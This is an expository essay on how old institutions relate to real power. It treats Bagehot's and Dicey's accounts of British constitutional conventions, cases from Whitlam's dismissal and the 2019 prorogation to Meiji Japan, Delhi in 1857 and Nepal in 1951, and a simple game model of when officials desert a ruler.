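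The two versions of the view also differ about who would turn against a ruler who broke the forms. Bagehot's argument implies that the public would become less willing to obey. On Boix and Svolik's account, the ruler's allies would worry first, even if the public never noticed, because the allies would have lost their means of checking on him. A ruler whose allies could no longer threaten him might drop the forms safely, as Pell could in the last row of the table.

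Some leaders have broken the rules without losing support. Frankenberg writes that a public may enjoy a leader's breaches of the constitution, giving Silvio Berlusconi in Italy as an example. Cases like this count against Bagehot's version, unless the leader had another source of loyalty, such as his own popularity. The prediction is easier to test on a ruler who still needed his allies when he broke the forms. If they stayed with him and the public went on obeying, the old institution was probably doing little for him.

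## The view that convention explains the gap, and the powers of the British Crown

Bagehot thought that most people mistook the ceremony for the government. On the convention view, nobody has to be mistaken. In *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* (1885), Dicey separated the laws of the constitution, which British courts enforce, from its conventions. The monarch may legally refuse to sign a bill but by convention signs every bill that both Houses of Parliament pass, so anyone who knows both rules knows that Parliament decides.

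Dicey thought most conventions were rules for using the prerogative, which he defined as whatever remains, at a given time, of the Crown's original discretionary power. For example, ministers resign when the House of Commons turns against them. In legal terms, this is a rule that the King must use his right to dismiss his servants as the Commons wish.

Dicey thought these conventions had one purpose, which was to make the King, the Lords and the ministers carry out, sooner or later, what the voters wanted. In his view, Parliament could do anything in law, but the electors were supreme in politics and could not pass laws themselves. This purpose distinguishes a convention from plain control by someone in the background. Everyone in Ostrey might know that Ada Pell decides, without any rule giving her the power or setting when she must give it up. A British prime minister uses the Crown's powers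 under rules that also require her to leave office if she loses an election.

Dicey was less confident that everyone understood this. He complained that lawyers kept describing the King in words that were the opposite of the truth. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century jurist, had called the King the sole magistrate of the nation and compared him to a Roman emperor who had collected the old offices, although the real executive was the cabinet. Dicey wrote that this language left most English people guessing how much authority the Crown had. He also denied that the King merely reigned, because he thought every monarch so far had personally influenced the government to an extent that nobody could define. He held that an informed person can find out who decides, but he did not claim that the official wording helps.

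### Powers that passed to ministers and powers that lapsed

Dicey noticed that ministers used some of the powers that lawyers attributed to the Crown, while others belonged to neither the King nor the ministers. The law books still said the King could set up courts, but if the cabinet had announced a new court of appeal without an Act of Parliament, people would have thought it had gone mad. The powers that passed to ministers are as strong as ever, and the monarch's signature still puts them into force, but nobody has the lapsed powers in practice.

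| Power | The monarch's position in law | Who decides today | Passed or lapsed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assent to bills | May refuse | The two Houses; nobody refuses | Refusal has lapsed |
| Appointing a prime minister | May choose anyone | Voters and parties, by producing a leader whom the Commons will support | Passed |
| Dismissing a prime minister | May dismiss at any time | The Commons, or the prime minister's own party | Disputed; unused in Britain since 1834 |
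| Dissolving Parliament for an election | May grant or refuse | The prime minister | Passed, perhaps with a right of refusal left over |
| Proroguing Parliament (ending its session, so that it cannot meet until the next one) | May do so by order | The prime minister, within limits that the courts set in 2019 | Passed |
| War and sending troops | May order it | The prime minister and cabinet, who sometimes ask the Commons first | Passed |
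| Treaties | May make them | Ministers; since 2010 the Commons has been able to hold up ratification | Passed |

Some of these arrangements are recent and weak. After the Iraq war of 2003, people began to expect a vote in the Commons before British forces attacked another country. In 2013 David Cameron lost such a vote on Syria and called off the planned strikes, but in 2018 Theresa May ordered strikes on Syrian targets without a vote.

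The old legal form can also be useful to ministers. In the early 1870s, when British army officers still bought their commissions, the Commons passed a bill to end the practice and the Lords rejected it. The cabinet then discovered that the Queen could end it by royal warrant, and she did. Dicey thought that the practice might have lasted into his own day if ending it had required an Act. Everyone knew that the cabinet had made the decision, but the prerogative gave ministers a way round the Lords. This supports the view that old forms work for the new rulers, though not in the way Bagehot described, because public reverence for the Queen played little part.

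### Why politicians obey rules that no court enforces

Dicey considered and rejected two common explanations of why politicians obey constitutional conventions. One was that ministers feared impeachment, but Parliament had impeached nobody for violating the constitution in more than 150 years, and a minister who feared impeachment would avoid summoning Parliament. The other was public opinion, but Dicey replied that the public also condemns murder and broken promises, and both still happen. His own explanation was that anyone who breaks an important convention will soon have to break the law as well.

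Suppose ministers did not call Parliament for two years. The annual Act that authorised military discipline would expire, so officers who went on enforcing discipline under it would be committing offences. Some taxes would lapse too, and citizens could sue anyone who kept collecting them. Officials such as the governors of the Bank of England could not lawfully release the money already collected. Ministers would need hundreds of people to risk prosecution for them. If ministers lost the confidence of the Commons but stayed in office, the Commons could put them in the same position by refusing to pass the annual Acts on the army and spending.

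Dicey's argument is a serious reply to the screen view, which treats control of soldiers and money as the real source of power. He argues that this control depends on laws that soon expire. But the mechanism works only while officers, bankers and judges care whether they break the law, and he accepted that it could not stop a coup. It also protects some conventions much better than others. Dicey conceded that ministers who already had their funding for the year could stay on for months after losing the support of the Commons without breaking any law.

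Brunclík (2025), in *More than Informal Institutions*, puts more weight on what officeholders think is proper. In 2023 Robert Fico's party won the Slovak election. By convention the president invites the leader of the largest party to form a government, but the constitution did not oblige President Zuzana Čaputová to choose him, and she had sued him for spreading lies about her. She invited him anyway, citing the convention. She may also have doubted that anyone else could win a majority, so duty may not have been her only reason.

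A talk published by the University of Toronto Faculty of Law objects that if conventions depend on conscience, they restrain only people who have one. Its example is Donald Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election. In the speaker's opinion, the customary rules held only because Trump's opponents happened to control the House of Representatives. Dicey claimed that the sanction he described would stop even the boldest adventurer. Several politicians and officials in British, Australian and Canadian history were bold enough to test this claim.

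### Refusing a bill

In March 1708 Parliament passed a bill to arm a militia in Scotland. Ministers then learned that a French fleet was bringing the exiled Stuart claimant to the Scottish coast, and they feared that the militia would join him. Queen Anne refused her assent on their advice. She faced no sanction. No British monarch has refused a bill since, and the Institute for Government now calls assent a formality. But the episode is a poor example of a monarch overruling her government, since her ministers wanted the refusal. It fits Dicey's account fairly well, even though the convention against refusing had not yet formed.

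The veto probably lapsed because ministers stopped needing it. Once the cabinet came from the majority in the Commons, it could stop most bills there. In September 2019, however, the Commons passed a bill against the government's wishes that required Boris Johnson to ask the European Union to delay Britain's departure. A few lawyers had argued that ministers could advise the Queen to refuse such a bill, but she signed it within days. This was an obvious time for ministers to use the veto if it had passed to them, so it had probably lapsed.

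George V came under more pressure to use the Crown's powers than any monarch since. In 1912 H.H. Asquith's Liberal government introduced a bill for Irish Home Rule, which would create a parliament in Dublin with limited powers. Under the Parliament Act of 1911, the Lords could only delay it. Unionists in Ulster began to arm. Andrew Bonar Law, the Conservative leader, told the King that he would have to choose between accepting the bill and dismissing his ministers, and that half his subjects would blame him either way. Asquith wrote to the King in 1913 that the royal veto was dead after two centuries without use, and that a monarch who dismissed a government with a majority would drag the Crown into party politics. The King pressed for a compromise and would have liked an election. In July 1914 the party leaders met at Buckingham Palace and failed to agree. The King signed the bill that September,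 after war had broken out, together with another that suspended it.

Asquith made the decision, and because the King broke no convention there was nothing to punish. The case supports Dicey on the veto, which the King did not use even with civil war in prospect. It also shows how uncertain the related rules were. Dicey opposed Home Rule, and in 1913 he publicly sided with those who thought the King could insist on an election. They could draw on his book, where he had written that a dissolution is proper whenever there is good reason to think that the Commons no longer represents the nation.

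### Dismissing a government

That argument rested on two earlier dismissals. In December 1783 George III dismissed a coalition that had a majority in the Commons and appointed William Pitt the Younger, who won the election of 1784. Dicey judged the election constitutional because the King believed, correctly, that the voters disagreed with their representatives.

William IV was less successful when he dismissed Lord Melbourne's government in November 1834, although it still had a majority. The government's leader in the Commons had inherited a peerage and had to move to the Lords, and the King disliked the successor Melbourne proposed. The Duke of Wellington looked after the government until Sir Robert Peel returned from Italy to become prime minister. Peel called an election and gained about a hundred seats, but not a majority. He resigned in April 1835 after several defeats in the Commons,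 and the King had to take Melbourne back.

William himself decided to dismiss the government, and no court could reverse his decision. The sanction was having to take back the government he had removed. His legal power let him dismiss ministers but not keep their replacements in office, which counts against the strict screen view and supports Dicey's claim that the voters had the last word. Dicey called the dissolution a mistake but thought the King might have had reasonable grounds for it. A monarch who follows this rule has to guess what the voters think, and no British monarch has dismissed a government since.

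Dicey's sanction relies on the Commons being able to withhold money. He noted difficulties where an elected upper house could also withhold it. In the colony of Victoria in 1878 and 1879, the upper house rejected the spending bill, and the ministry dismissed officials it could no longer pay. A British government could threaten to create enough new lords to win the vote, but Victoria's ministry could not add councillors because they were elected.

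Australia had a similar dispute in 1975. Gough Whitlam's Labor government controlled the House of Representatives but not the Senate. When a Labor senator from Queensland died, the state's government broke a convention by replacing him with a critic of Whitlam, which made it easier for the opposition to delay the Whitlam government's funding. In October the Senate refused to vote on the spending bills unless Whitlam called an election. Whitlam would not, and funds were due to run out within weeks.

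On 11 November Whitlam went to ask the Governor-General, Sir John Kerr, for an election for half the Senate. Kerr represented the Queen, and Whitlam had chosen him for the post. Kerr handed him a letter of dismissal and appointed the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, who had agreed to get the spending bills passed and call an election for both houses. The Senate passed the bills that afternoon. The House passed a motion of no confidence in Fraser, but Kerr dissolved Parliament before agreeing to see the Speaker of the House. Fraser won the December election by a landslide.

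Kerr made the decision to dismiss Whitlam himself. In letters that Australia's National Archives released in 2020, he told the Palace that he had thought it better for the Queen not to know in advance. When the Speaker asked the Queen to restore Whitlam, her private secretary replied that the Australian constitution gave the power to the Governor-General. Brunclík, who treats the dismissal as a breach of convention, records that Kerr faced a wave of criticism and eventually left Australia, and that Parliament hid his portrait to keep people from defacing it. Kerr's defenders reply that Whitlam broke the rules first, because a prime minister who cannot get money from Parliament must resign or call an election.

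Kerr's dismissal of Whitlam is the best evidence here for the view that people can revive a dormant power. Control of soldiers and wages had not changed hands before Kerr wrote his letter, and the civil service accepted Fraser as prime minister within hours. Fraser's allies did already control the supply of money, as a defender of the screen view could answer, but that control came from the Senate's formal right to vote on it. Withholding money brought down the government, as Dicey said it would, but the case is awkward for him because that government still had a majority in the lower house.

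### Suspending and dissolving Parliament

In 2008, Canada's prime minister used a formal power to avoid a vote in the assembly that could remove him. Stephen Harper's Conservatives had won the October election without a majority. By 1 December, two opposition parties had agreed to form a coalition with the support of a third, and they planned to defeat him in a vote on 8 December. On 4 December, Harper asked the Governor General, Michaëlle Jean, to prorogue Parliament until late January. She agreed after meeting him for more than two hours. When Parliament returned, the coalition had fallen apart, the Liberals had a new leader, and Harper was able to pass his budget.

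Jean granted Harper's request to prorogue Parliament, although people still disagree about whether she could properly have refused. Harper faced no sanction and won a majority in 2011. Dicey could correctly reply that the government still had to return to Parliament for money, but seven weeks were long enough for the majority against Harper to break up. The episode counts against Dicey's claim that conventions secure the will of the elected house, and it supports the view that an old form can be useful to whoever holds power.

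When Boris Johnson tried something similar in 2019, the courts stopped him. In August he advised the Queen to prorogue Parliament for about five weeks, shortly before Britain was due to leave the European Union, and she approved the order. The High Court in London held that this was a political question on which judges could not rule, but Scotland's highest civil court held that the prorogation was unlawful. On 24 September the UK Supreme Court agreed with the Scottish judges by eleven votes to none. It held that a prorogation is unlawful if it stops Parliament from doing its constitutional work without a reasonable justification. Johnson had given the court no such justification, so the order was void, and Parliament met again the next day.

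Boris Johnson decided to prorogue Parliament in 2019, and the Supreme Court ruled the prorogation unlawful. Dicey had defined conventions as rules that courts do not enforce, and the court did not enforce one here. It noted that nobody in the case had denied that the Queen was bound by convention to accept Johnson's advice, and it gave no opinion of its own. If she was bound, no one inside the Crown could stop a prime minister from ordering a prorogation, which is why a legal limit mattered. Voters did not punish Johnson, who won a large majority that December. In Canada, Justin Trudeau announced in January 2025 that he would resign and obtained a prorogation until March. Two citizens challenged it in the Federal Court, which ruled in March that judges could review such a decision but that the challengers had not shown that Trudeau had exceeded his powers.

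The power to dissolve Parliament went in the opposite direction. An Act of 2011 took it away from the Crown, so that an early election required either a two-thirds vote of the Commons or a vote of no confidence. In 2019 Johnson asked for an election three times and fell short of two-thirds each time, so the formal rule stopped a prime minister from doing what he wanted until Parliament passed a special Act. The Dissolution and Calling of Parliament Act 2022 repealed the 2011 Act and made the old prerogative usable again, as if Parliament had never removed it. It also barred the courts from questioning the prerogative's use.

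Rishi Sunak became the first prime minister to use the restored power when he called the election of July 2024. In the debates before the Act, ministers accepted that a prime minister requests a dissolution, which implies that the monarch may refuse. Since the courts cannot intervene, the monarch is the only remaining check, and it is unclear what would justify a refusal. The Act shows that Parliament can revive a power by ordinary legislation. It is harder to say whether the conventions around the power came back unchanged, because they had been out of use for eleven years.

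### When a convention becomes law

Brunclík argues that convention and law differ by degree, and sets out five stages between them. First, officials follow a practice without stating it as a rule, as when British monarchs stopped attending cabinet meetings in the eighteenth century. Next, people state the rule aloud. Then public documents, such as parliamentary records, confirm that it exists. After that, an official manual sets it out, as Britain's Ministerial Code does for ministers, and a prime minister or parliament can dismiss people who break it. Finally, judges begin to take notice of it.

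A court can influence a government without giving an order. In 1981 the Canadian government planned to ask the British Parliament to amend Canada's constitution, although most provinces objected. The Supreme Court of Canada said that this would be legal but would break a convention requiring substantial agreement among the provinces. The government then resumed negotiations and reached an agreement with nine of the ten provinces.

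Parliaments can also turn a convention into law. Americans observed a two-term limit for presidents by custom until Franklin Roosevelt won four elections, and a constitutional amendment made the limit law in 1951. Australia did the same in 1977 with its rule for replacing senators, which Queensland had broken. Brunclík cites the opinion that a convention then ceases to be one, but this depends on how the law is worded. In 2016 the British Parliament put into an Act its practice of not normally legislating on devolved matters without the Scottish Parliament's consent. The Supreme Court held a year later that the practice was still a political convention, which judges could not enforce.

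Brunclík also sorts conventions by their relation to the constitution's text. Some clarify an unclear clause or add what it leaves out, and these take no power away from any office. Others lead officials to leave a power unused, or establish a practice that contradicts the text, and these can create a gap between formal and effective power. Hungarian presidents, for example, may propose bills but have not done so since 1995. Dicey's own example was the American electors who formally choose the president. The framers meant them to use their own judgment, but by his time they just recorded their party's vote. In 1876, when a few Republican electors could have settled a dangerous dispute by switching sides, none did.

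### What King's consent conceals

An interested citizen could look up all the rules described so far. King's consent, called Queen's consent until 2022, is harder to defend as open. When a bill would affect the monarch's prerogatives, property or personal interests, Parliament asks for the monarch's consent before it can pass the bill. Royal assent is a separate step at the end. The Institute for Government describes King's consent as another formality that no monarch would refuse in practice.

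Part of this power has clearly passed to ministers. In 1999 a Labour backbencher, Tam Dalyell, introduced a bill to require a vote in Parliament before military action against Iraq. Because the bill affected the war prerogative, it needed the Queen's consent, which she refused on the advice of her ministers. The bill failed without a debate. This fits Dicey's account, although the government gained a way to block a bill without arguing against it.

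The press evidence concerns the monarch's own influence. In 2021 the Guardian published National Archives papers about a 1973 bill to make company share ownership more transparent. The Queen's lawyers lobbied in December 1973, according to Verfassungsblog (2021). The Conversation's *The Queen's Gambit* reports that her personal solicitor persuaded officials to change the draft so that the public would not learn of her shareholdings. BBC News' *Queen shown legislation by convention, Buckingham Palace says* reported that more than 1,000 draft laws had gone through the consent procedure. According to a Scottish government memo described in Scottish Legal News' *Scottish government memo details secret changes sought by the Queen*, it was "almost certain" that, before introducing some bills, officials had changed them to meet concerns about consent. The Guardian's *Queen’s secret influence on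 Scottish law revealed* counted at least 67 Scottish bills that she had vetted.

In a statement that Royal Central printed, Buckingham Palace replied that the monarch's role was "purely formal". It said that she always consented when the government asked her to, that she acted solely on ministers' advice, and that any claim that she had blocked legislation was "simply incorrect". This could all be true without contradicting the Guardian's main finding, because the papers describe lawyers getting a draft changed, which left her no reason to refuse consent. The papers don't prove that officials gave way because they feared a refusal. Other wealthy landowners and shareholders lobby ministers too, but the Queen's lawyers had the advantage of a procedure that gave them drafts early. The UK government's *King's and Prince's Consent Pamphlet* still has a section on keeping the Palace informed of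 later developments in a bill.

Dicey's account allows for some of this, since he always said that the monarch had personal influence of uncertain extent. But it cannot treat that influence as open, because members of Parliament debating a bill could not know what officials had already removed from it. Historians may eventually be able to measure how much the Queen's lawyers obtained. The Conversation reports that British records about members of the royal family stay closed for at least five years after their death, so records about Elizabeth II will stay closed until at least September 2027.

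## The view that unused institutions can be revived

When Sir John Kerr dismissed Gough Whitlam in 1975, he used a legal power that no Governor-General had used against a prime minister before. A dormant power like this exists on paper and goes unused, but somebody could still use it. A whole body can be dormant too, as Ostrey's council would be if it kept meeting every month while Ada Pell decided what it approved. On the revival view, a ruler who keeps an old institution for convenience also keeps something others can use against her.

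The council already has four things that Pell's opponents would otherwise have to create. It has a salaried clerk and treasurer who know where the files are. Its boundaries are settled, so nobody needs to argue about which streets belong to Ostrey or who may vote there. Its charter gives it a legal claim, so a constable who obeys the council instead of Pell can say that he is only doing his duty. Finally, everyone in town knows its name, so people who want to be rid of Pell will probably all think of the council, even if they don't dare to discuss who should replace her.

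An institution's boundary, charter or name can last for centuries after the people who knew how to run it are gone. A long-dormant institution may have little left except its name and its legal claim. Reviving it then requires new staff, and much of the power will probably go to whoever supplies them.

A ruler cannot easily remove the danger and keep the benefits. The land committee that lets Pell's allies check her accounts is also a place where they could agree to remove her. Valerie Bunce made a similar argument about communist states in *Subversive Institutions* (1999), as King (2000) explains in *Post-Postcommunism*. Communist rulers built dense networks of institutions to control society, but over time these institutions divided the powerful and strengthened the weak. Bunce wanted scholars to look at institutions "as films, not snapshots", because their effects can reverse. However,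 she was explaining a collapse that had already happened, and it is much harder to predict which institutions will weaken the rulers who built them.

### When an official should desert

Suppose that an Ostrey constable is deciding whether to stop taking Pell's orders. If enough other officials desert her too, she falls, and he ends up 4 better off than if he had stayed loyal. If too few do, she sacks him, and he ends up 6 worse off. Let p be the chance, in his opinion, that enough others will desert. His expected gain from deserting is

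4p − 6(1 − p) = 10p − 6.

This is above zero only when p is more than 0.6, so he deserts only if he thinks success is more than 60 per cent likely. The other officials make the same calculation, so each does what he expects the others to do, as in Claus's account of shadow systems. If they all come to expect each other to desert, Pell can lose the town in a day.

The deserters also have to back the same replacement. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not arrange a place. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. Schelling called such an obvious choice a focal point, and a charter that specifies who governs the town can serve as one. Let q be the chance that enough officials are ready to leave Pell, and r the chance that those who leave then agree on one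 alternative. The chance of success, p, is q × r.

| Situation | q | r | p | Expected gain | Does he desert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rival groups each claim to replace Pell | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.27 | −3.3 | No |
| The charter says that the council governs | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | +1.2 | Yes |
| The charter says so, but Pell looks secure | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | −1.5 | No |

In the last row the constable would stay loyal even if r were 1, because p would still be only 0.5. An old institution cannot bring down a ruler whom most officials expect to survive. Something else, such as a lost war or an empty treasury, has to raise q first. A legal claim may also reduce the loss from failure. If a court might later reinstate officials who had obeyed the council, the loss could fall from 6 to 4, and the constable would need only a 50 per cent chance of success.

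A defender of the screen view can accept everything said about q, since wages and weapons largely determine who is ready to desert. The disagreement is about r. A popular general or a well-organised party might unite the deserters just as well as an old council, in which case the council would add nothing. So the question for each historical case is what the old name did that a new one could not have.

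### Japan, 1858 to 1868

The shoguns left the emperor in place for nearly seven hundred years. Engelsberg Ideas' *A global history of power* dates the arrangement to the end of the twelfth century, when the court made Minamoto no Yoritomo shogun and he set up a military government that left the emperor sovereign in name but politically inert. The Tokugawa family, who ruled from Edo (now Tokyo) beginning in the early seventeenth century, still had the court send messengers to appoint each new shogun, as SamuraiWiki's *Shogunal investiture* describes. The court also granted ranks, which gave a lord no power in Kyoto but affected his privileges and his chances of office under the shogun. In 1606 Tokugawa Ieyasu, the family's first shogun, ordered the court to give no warrior a rank without his recommendation, according to SamuraiWiki.

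Historians have often called the emperor of this period sovereign in name only, a phrase Bob Tadashi Wakabayashi took up in *In Name Only* (1991). He accepts that the emperors did not govern, but argues that the name mattered because the court remained the source of titles that warriors valued. The shoguns never established a sovereign title of their own. In 1711 an adviser, Arai Hakuseki, had Korean envoys address the shogun as king of Japan, but a later shogun dropped the title. If Wakabayashi is right, the revival in Japan was less dramatic than it seems, because the court always had titles that warriors wanted and the shogunate had succeeded in controlling how the court granted them.

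The shogunate weakened that control itself. In 1857 it agreed to receive Townsend Harris, an American envoy who wanted a trade treaty. Steele's *Townsend Harris on the Art of Diplomacy* reprints the order for an official to notify the court of the audience "for His Majesty's information". In 1858 the shogunate went further and asked the emperor to approve the new treaties. Hatano's *The Building of the Meiji State and Constitutional Government* (2018) explains that it wanted to prevent criticism from the strongest domains, the territories of the regional lords. The court feared opening the country to foreigners and refused. The shogunate signed anyway, but its leadership was weaker than before.

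The emperor's refusal to approve the treaties in 1858 did not stop them, but it gave the shogunate's critics a grievance that they could state as loyalty to him. On the strict screen view, the refusal should have made no difference, because the court had no army and the shogunate still had its own. The refusal also affected foreigners who owed the emperor no allegiance. *Who is the Sovereign of Japan?* (Fukuoka 2022) shows that the shogunate hid it from the Western diplomats who moved to Edo in 1859. When they learned of it, around 1862, they concluded that Japan's true sovereign had not ratified their treaties. In 1865 they used a display of warships to get his approval.

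Military power then began to shift. Samurai from the Chōshū domain, who wanted to expel the foreigners, gained control of the court, but troops from the Aizu and Satsuma domains drove them out in 1863. The next year Chōshū sent an army to the palace and lost. In 1866 Satsuma secretly allied with Chōshū and supplied it with arms, and Chōshū defeated the shogunate's expedition against it. *The Meiji Restoration*, an overview on nippon.com, describes the shogunate's defeat as a huge boost to the opposition.

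The shogunate had lost a war before it lost the government, as the screen view would predict. But Satsuma and Chōshū had recently fought each other, and Hatano notes that even the stronger domains could not overpower the rest on their own. They also disagreed about whether to admit foreigners. Other lords would have had little reason to accept a government in Satsuma's name, but they could obey the emperor without submitting to a rival. The emperor's name therefore probably won acceptance that a new one could not have.

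The last shogun, Tokugawa Yoshinobu, also tried to use the emperor's name. In November 1867 he formally returned his powers to the emperor, who had just turned fifteen, and expected to take part in the new government. On 3 January 1868 his opponents seized the palace and issued a proclamation in the emperor's name. The proclamation, translated in *Establishment of the Meiji Government, 1868*, abolished the office of shogun and the regents, who held the highest offices of the old court. The restoration therefore removed much of the set of institutions through which emperors had formerly ruled. The proclamation also created three new offices to handle all administration. The president was an imperial prince, but five domains, including Satsuma, had three advisers each.

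Yoshinobu's exclusion was not yet certain, and moderates in the new government briefly won agreement that he could join the cabinet. Then Satsuma's agents provoked his followers in Edo, and he let his troops advance on Kyoto. They lost, and the civil war continued until 1869.

### Delhi, 1857

The Mughal emperors had once ruled most of India. In 1857 the last of them, Bahadur Shah II, was over eighty and lived in Delhi's Red Fort on a pension from the East India Company, the British trading company that had become the real government. He still had his title, palace and court. The Company had based its own legal position partly on his family's authority. His grandfather had granted it the right to collect the revenues of Bengal in 1765, and it struck coins in the emperor's name until 1835. But by 1857 it had decided that his heir would lose the royal title and leave the fort.

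On 10 May 1857 Indian soldiers in the East India Company's army mutinied at Meerut, about forty miles from Delhi, and went to the city overnight. They asked the Mughal emperor to lead them. He hesitated before giving his support, and the Indian regiments stationed at Delhi joined the revolt. Through the summer, other mutinous regiments went to Delhi, although they had no common commander and could have gone elsewhere. Rebels at Lucknow crowned a son of the region's deposed king and acknowledged the emperor as his overlord.

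In this case the use of force clearly came first. The soldiers had their own grievances, including rifle cartridges they believed were greased with animal fat, and they had rebelled before they reached the palace. In the terms of the game, the mutiny raised q and the emperor's name raised r. The name also put some people off. Sikhs remembered Mughal persecution, which may be one reason many of them fought for the British.

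Bahadur Shah did not govern even during the revolt. The soldiers set up a council of ten, six of them from the army, and he could not raise enough money to pay the troops. The British recaptured Delhi in September, and one of their officers shot two of the emperor's sons and a grandson. A military court convicted Bahadur Shah of rebellion, and the British exiled him to Rangoon, where he died in 1862. The historian F.W. Buckler argued in 1922 that the Company was legally the emperor's vassal and had rebelled against him.

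The Company lost power too when Parliament transferred its territories to the Crown in 1858. Queen Victoria took the title Empress of India in 1876, and her officials proclaimed it the next January at a large assembly in Delhi. The British apparently thought an Indian imperial title was useful to them and would be dangerous if someone else held it. This fits Bagehot's view better than the view that such forms are worthless.

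### Nepal, 1950 to 1951

In 1846 an army officer, Jung Bahadur, took control of Nepal after a massacre of leading nobles. His family, the Ranas, ruled for the next century as hereditary prime ministers under a royal decree of 1856. The Shah kings kept the throne, but the Ranas watched them closely and made the decisions.

The Rana family lost an important ally in 1947, when British rule in India ended. The Nepali Congress, a party that exiles had founded in India, was preparing an armed revolt with money from Ranas whose relatives had excluded them from the succession. On 6 November 1950 King Tribhuvan drove out of his palace, supposedly on a hunting trip, and took refuge in the Indian embassy with most of his family. The next day the prime minister, Mohan Shumsher, crowned the only grandson the king had left behind, three-year-old Gyanendra.

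The Ranas thus behaved as if they needed a king but any king would do. India refused to recognise the child as king and flew Tribhuvan to Delhi. Congress fighters crossed the border and took the town of Birgunj, but government troops soon recaptured it. In January the governor of Palpa, a Rana whom the family had removed from the line of succession, joined the rebels. Mohan Shumsher then agreed to take Tribhuvan back.

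India arguably decided the outcome, since it controlled most of Nepal's trade routes and could have brought down the Ranas on behalf of anyone, but the king's escape gave it a ruler to support who was already the lawful head of state. Officials in Kathmandu could therefore expect India, the Congress and the royalists to back the same man. Without him, the officials would have had to choose between their employers and a party of exiles whose attack had failed.

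Tribhuvan returned in February 1951 and announced a cabinet split evenly between Ranas and Congress members, with Mohan Shumsher still prime minister. The cabinet lasted until November. After that the palace appointed and dismissed governments, and in December 1960 Tribhuvan's son Mahendra removed an elected government and ruled by himself. Tribhuvan had promised that an elected assembly would write a constitution. Nepal did not elect one until 2008, and it abolished the monarchy, ending the reign of King Gyanendra.

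### Who gains from a revival

| Office | Staffed posts | Boundaries | Legal claim | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor of Japan | A court in Kyoto, with no national administration | Those of the country the shogun ruled | He appointed every shogun | Known throughout Japan |
| Mughal emperor | A palace household | No agreed ones | The Company's revenue grant of 1765 | Known across northern India, but disliked by many Sikhs |
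| King of Nepal | A household that the Ranas watched | Those of the country the Ranas ruled | The Ranas' decree of 1856 | Known in Nepal and to foreign governments |

None of these offices had working ministries or a territory separate from the ruler's, so the three cases provide little evidence about the value of staffed posts and boundaries. The Soviet republics had both and are a better test. In the three cases, legal claims and names were enough to attract supporters but not to run a country.

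In Japan and Delhi, the people who supplied the staff and the soldiers also made the decisions. Hatano reports that the shogun's camp and its opponents agreed that the court should not take an active part in politics. After 1868, leaders from Satsuma and Chōshū ran the government. In 1871 they assembled 8,000 soldiers from Satsuma, Chōshū and Tosa and abolished all the domains, including their own. The constitution of 1889 made the emperor "sacred and inviolable" and gave him command of the forces and the right to appoint and dismiss the cabinet. On paper he was an absolute ruler, but the same clique still governed, so the revival created a new gap between formal and effective power. *The Meiji Restoration* attributes the later years of militarism and war to a literal reading of the constitution's statement that the emperor held supreme power.

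In Nepal, by contrast, the king himself gained power. He had left the palace on his own initiative, and neither the Ranas nor the Congress was strong enough to govern without him. A long-dormant office therefore tends to serve someone else when it is revived, but not always. It seems to do so when a single well-organised group carries out the revival, as Satsuma and Chōshū did. When several rivals need the officeholder to settle their disputes, he may be able to play them off against each other.

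Control of the monarch mattered in all three places. The Japanese domains fought over the palace, the soldiers from Meerut went straight to the Red Fort, and the Ranas lost control of events when the king escaped to an embassy. A council or a written right is harder to seize than a monarch, but it cannot escape as the king did.

### The revivals that failed

The strongest objection to this evidence is that successful revivals are better remembered than failed ones. The Meiji Restoration is much better known than Japan's earlier attempts to restore imperial rule. In 1221 the retired emperor Go-Toba called on warriors to overthrow the military government's leader, whose army then occupied Kyoto and sent Go-Toba into exile. The emperor Go-Daigo took back power in 1333 with the help of the warrior Ashikaga Takauji, but within three years Takauji had turned on him and founded a new line of shoguns.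 The Roman Senate tried to take back control in AD 41 and failed within days. The failed revival of Mughal rule in Delhi in 1857 is well known mainly because the revolt around it was so large.

For many dormant offices, no one even attempted a revival. In 751 Pippin, the mayor of the palace who already governed the Franks, sent the last Merovingian king to a monastery and took the crown himself, with the pope's approval. No powerful group tried to use the old king against him, so a list of revivals would leave out the Merovingians.

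People who want to overthrow a government usually look for an old name to justify themselves, and most countries have several to choose from. Once they have won, the name they picked looks in hindsight like the obvious choice. The men who seized the palace in 1868 called their government a restoration, though most of its offices were new.

A fair test of the revival view compares rulers who kept an old office with similar rulers who abolished it. Suppose that forty rulers who kept the office each face a serious crisis, and eight of them lose power to people acting in its name. If eight of forty similar rulers who abolished the office also fall in the same kind of crisis, to a party or a general, then keeping the office made no difference to the chance of falling. If only two of them fall, the revival view has much better support.

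A researcher would have to draw up both groups before looking at the outcomes. The first should contain every office that had lost control of its main decisions by a chosen date, including those that nobody later tried to use. Pepinsky's objection that rulers choose which offices to keep also applies here, so the groups would need to match in the ruler's army, money and foreign support. The researcher would also need to decide whether a revival requires the old officeholder to decide something or only requires somebody else to win in his name. Nepal is a success under either rule, while Japan is doubtful under the first and a success under the second.

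The study should also record how many people died in each change of power. Hatano puts the deaths in Japan's Restoration and the later samurai rebellions at under 30,000, against more than a million for the French Revolution and the Napoleonic Wars. Keeping an old name might make it easier for the losers to surrender, since they can submit to the emperor rather than to their enemies. But Hatano says Japan avoided a major civil war because of a shared fear of foreign powers, and we can't tell from one country which explanation is right. Federations may be easier to compare, because a researcher can list all their member units in advance.

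## Whether Augustus was bound by the republican offices he kept

Augustus left in place yearly magistrates, a public treasury and a Senate that met regularly. If old offices can restrain a man who has taken over their decisions, these were more likely to do so than the courts of the powerless monarchs in Kyoto and Delhi.

According to Roman tradition, the Romans replaced their kings with two consuls in 509 BC. The consuls led the government and the armies, and praetors, the next rank down, ran the law courts. Ten tribunes protected ordinary citizens, and each of them could propose laws or veto what other officials did. Citizens elected all these officials for one-year terms. Former officials sat in the Senate for life. The Senate's legal role was mostly to give advice, but it also managed the state's money and decided which provinces former consuls and praetors would govern. In an emergency,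 one man could become dictator for up to six months.

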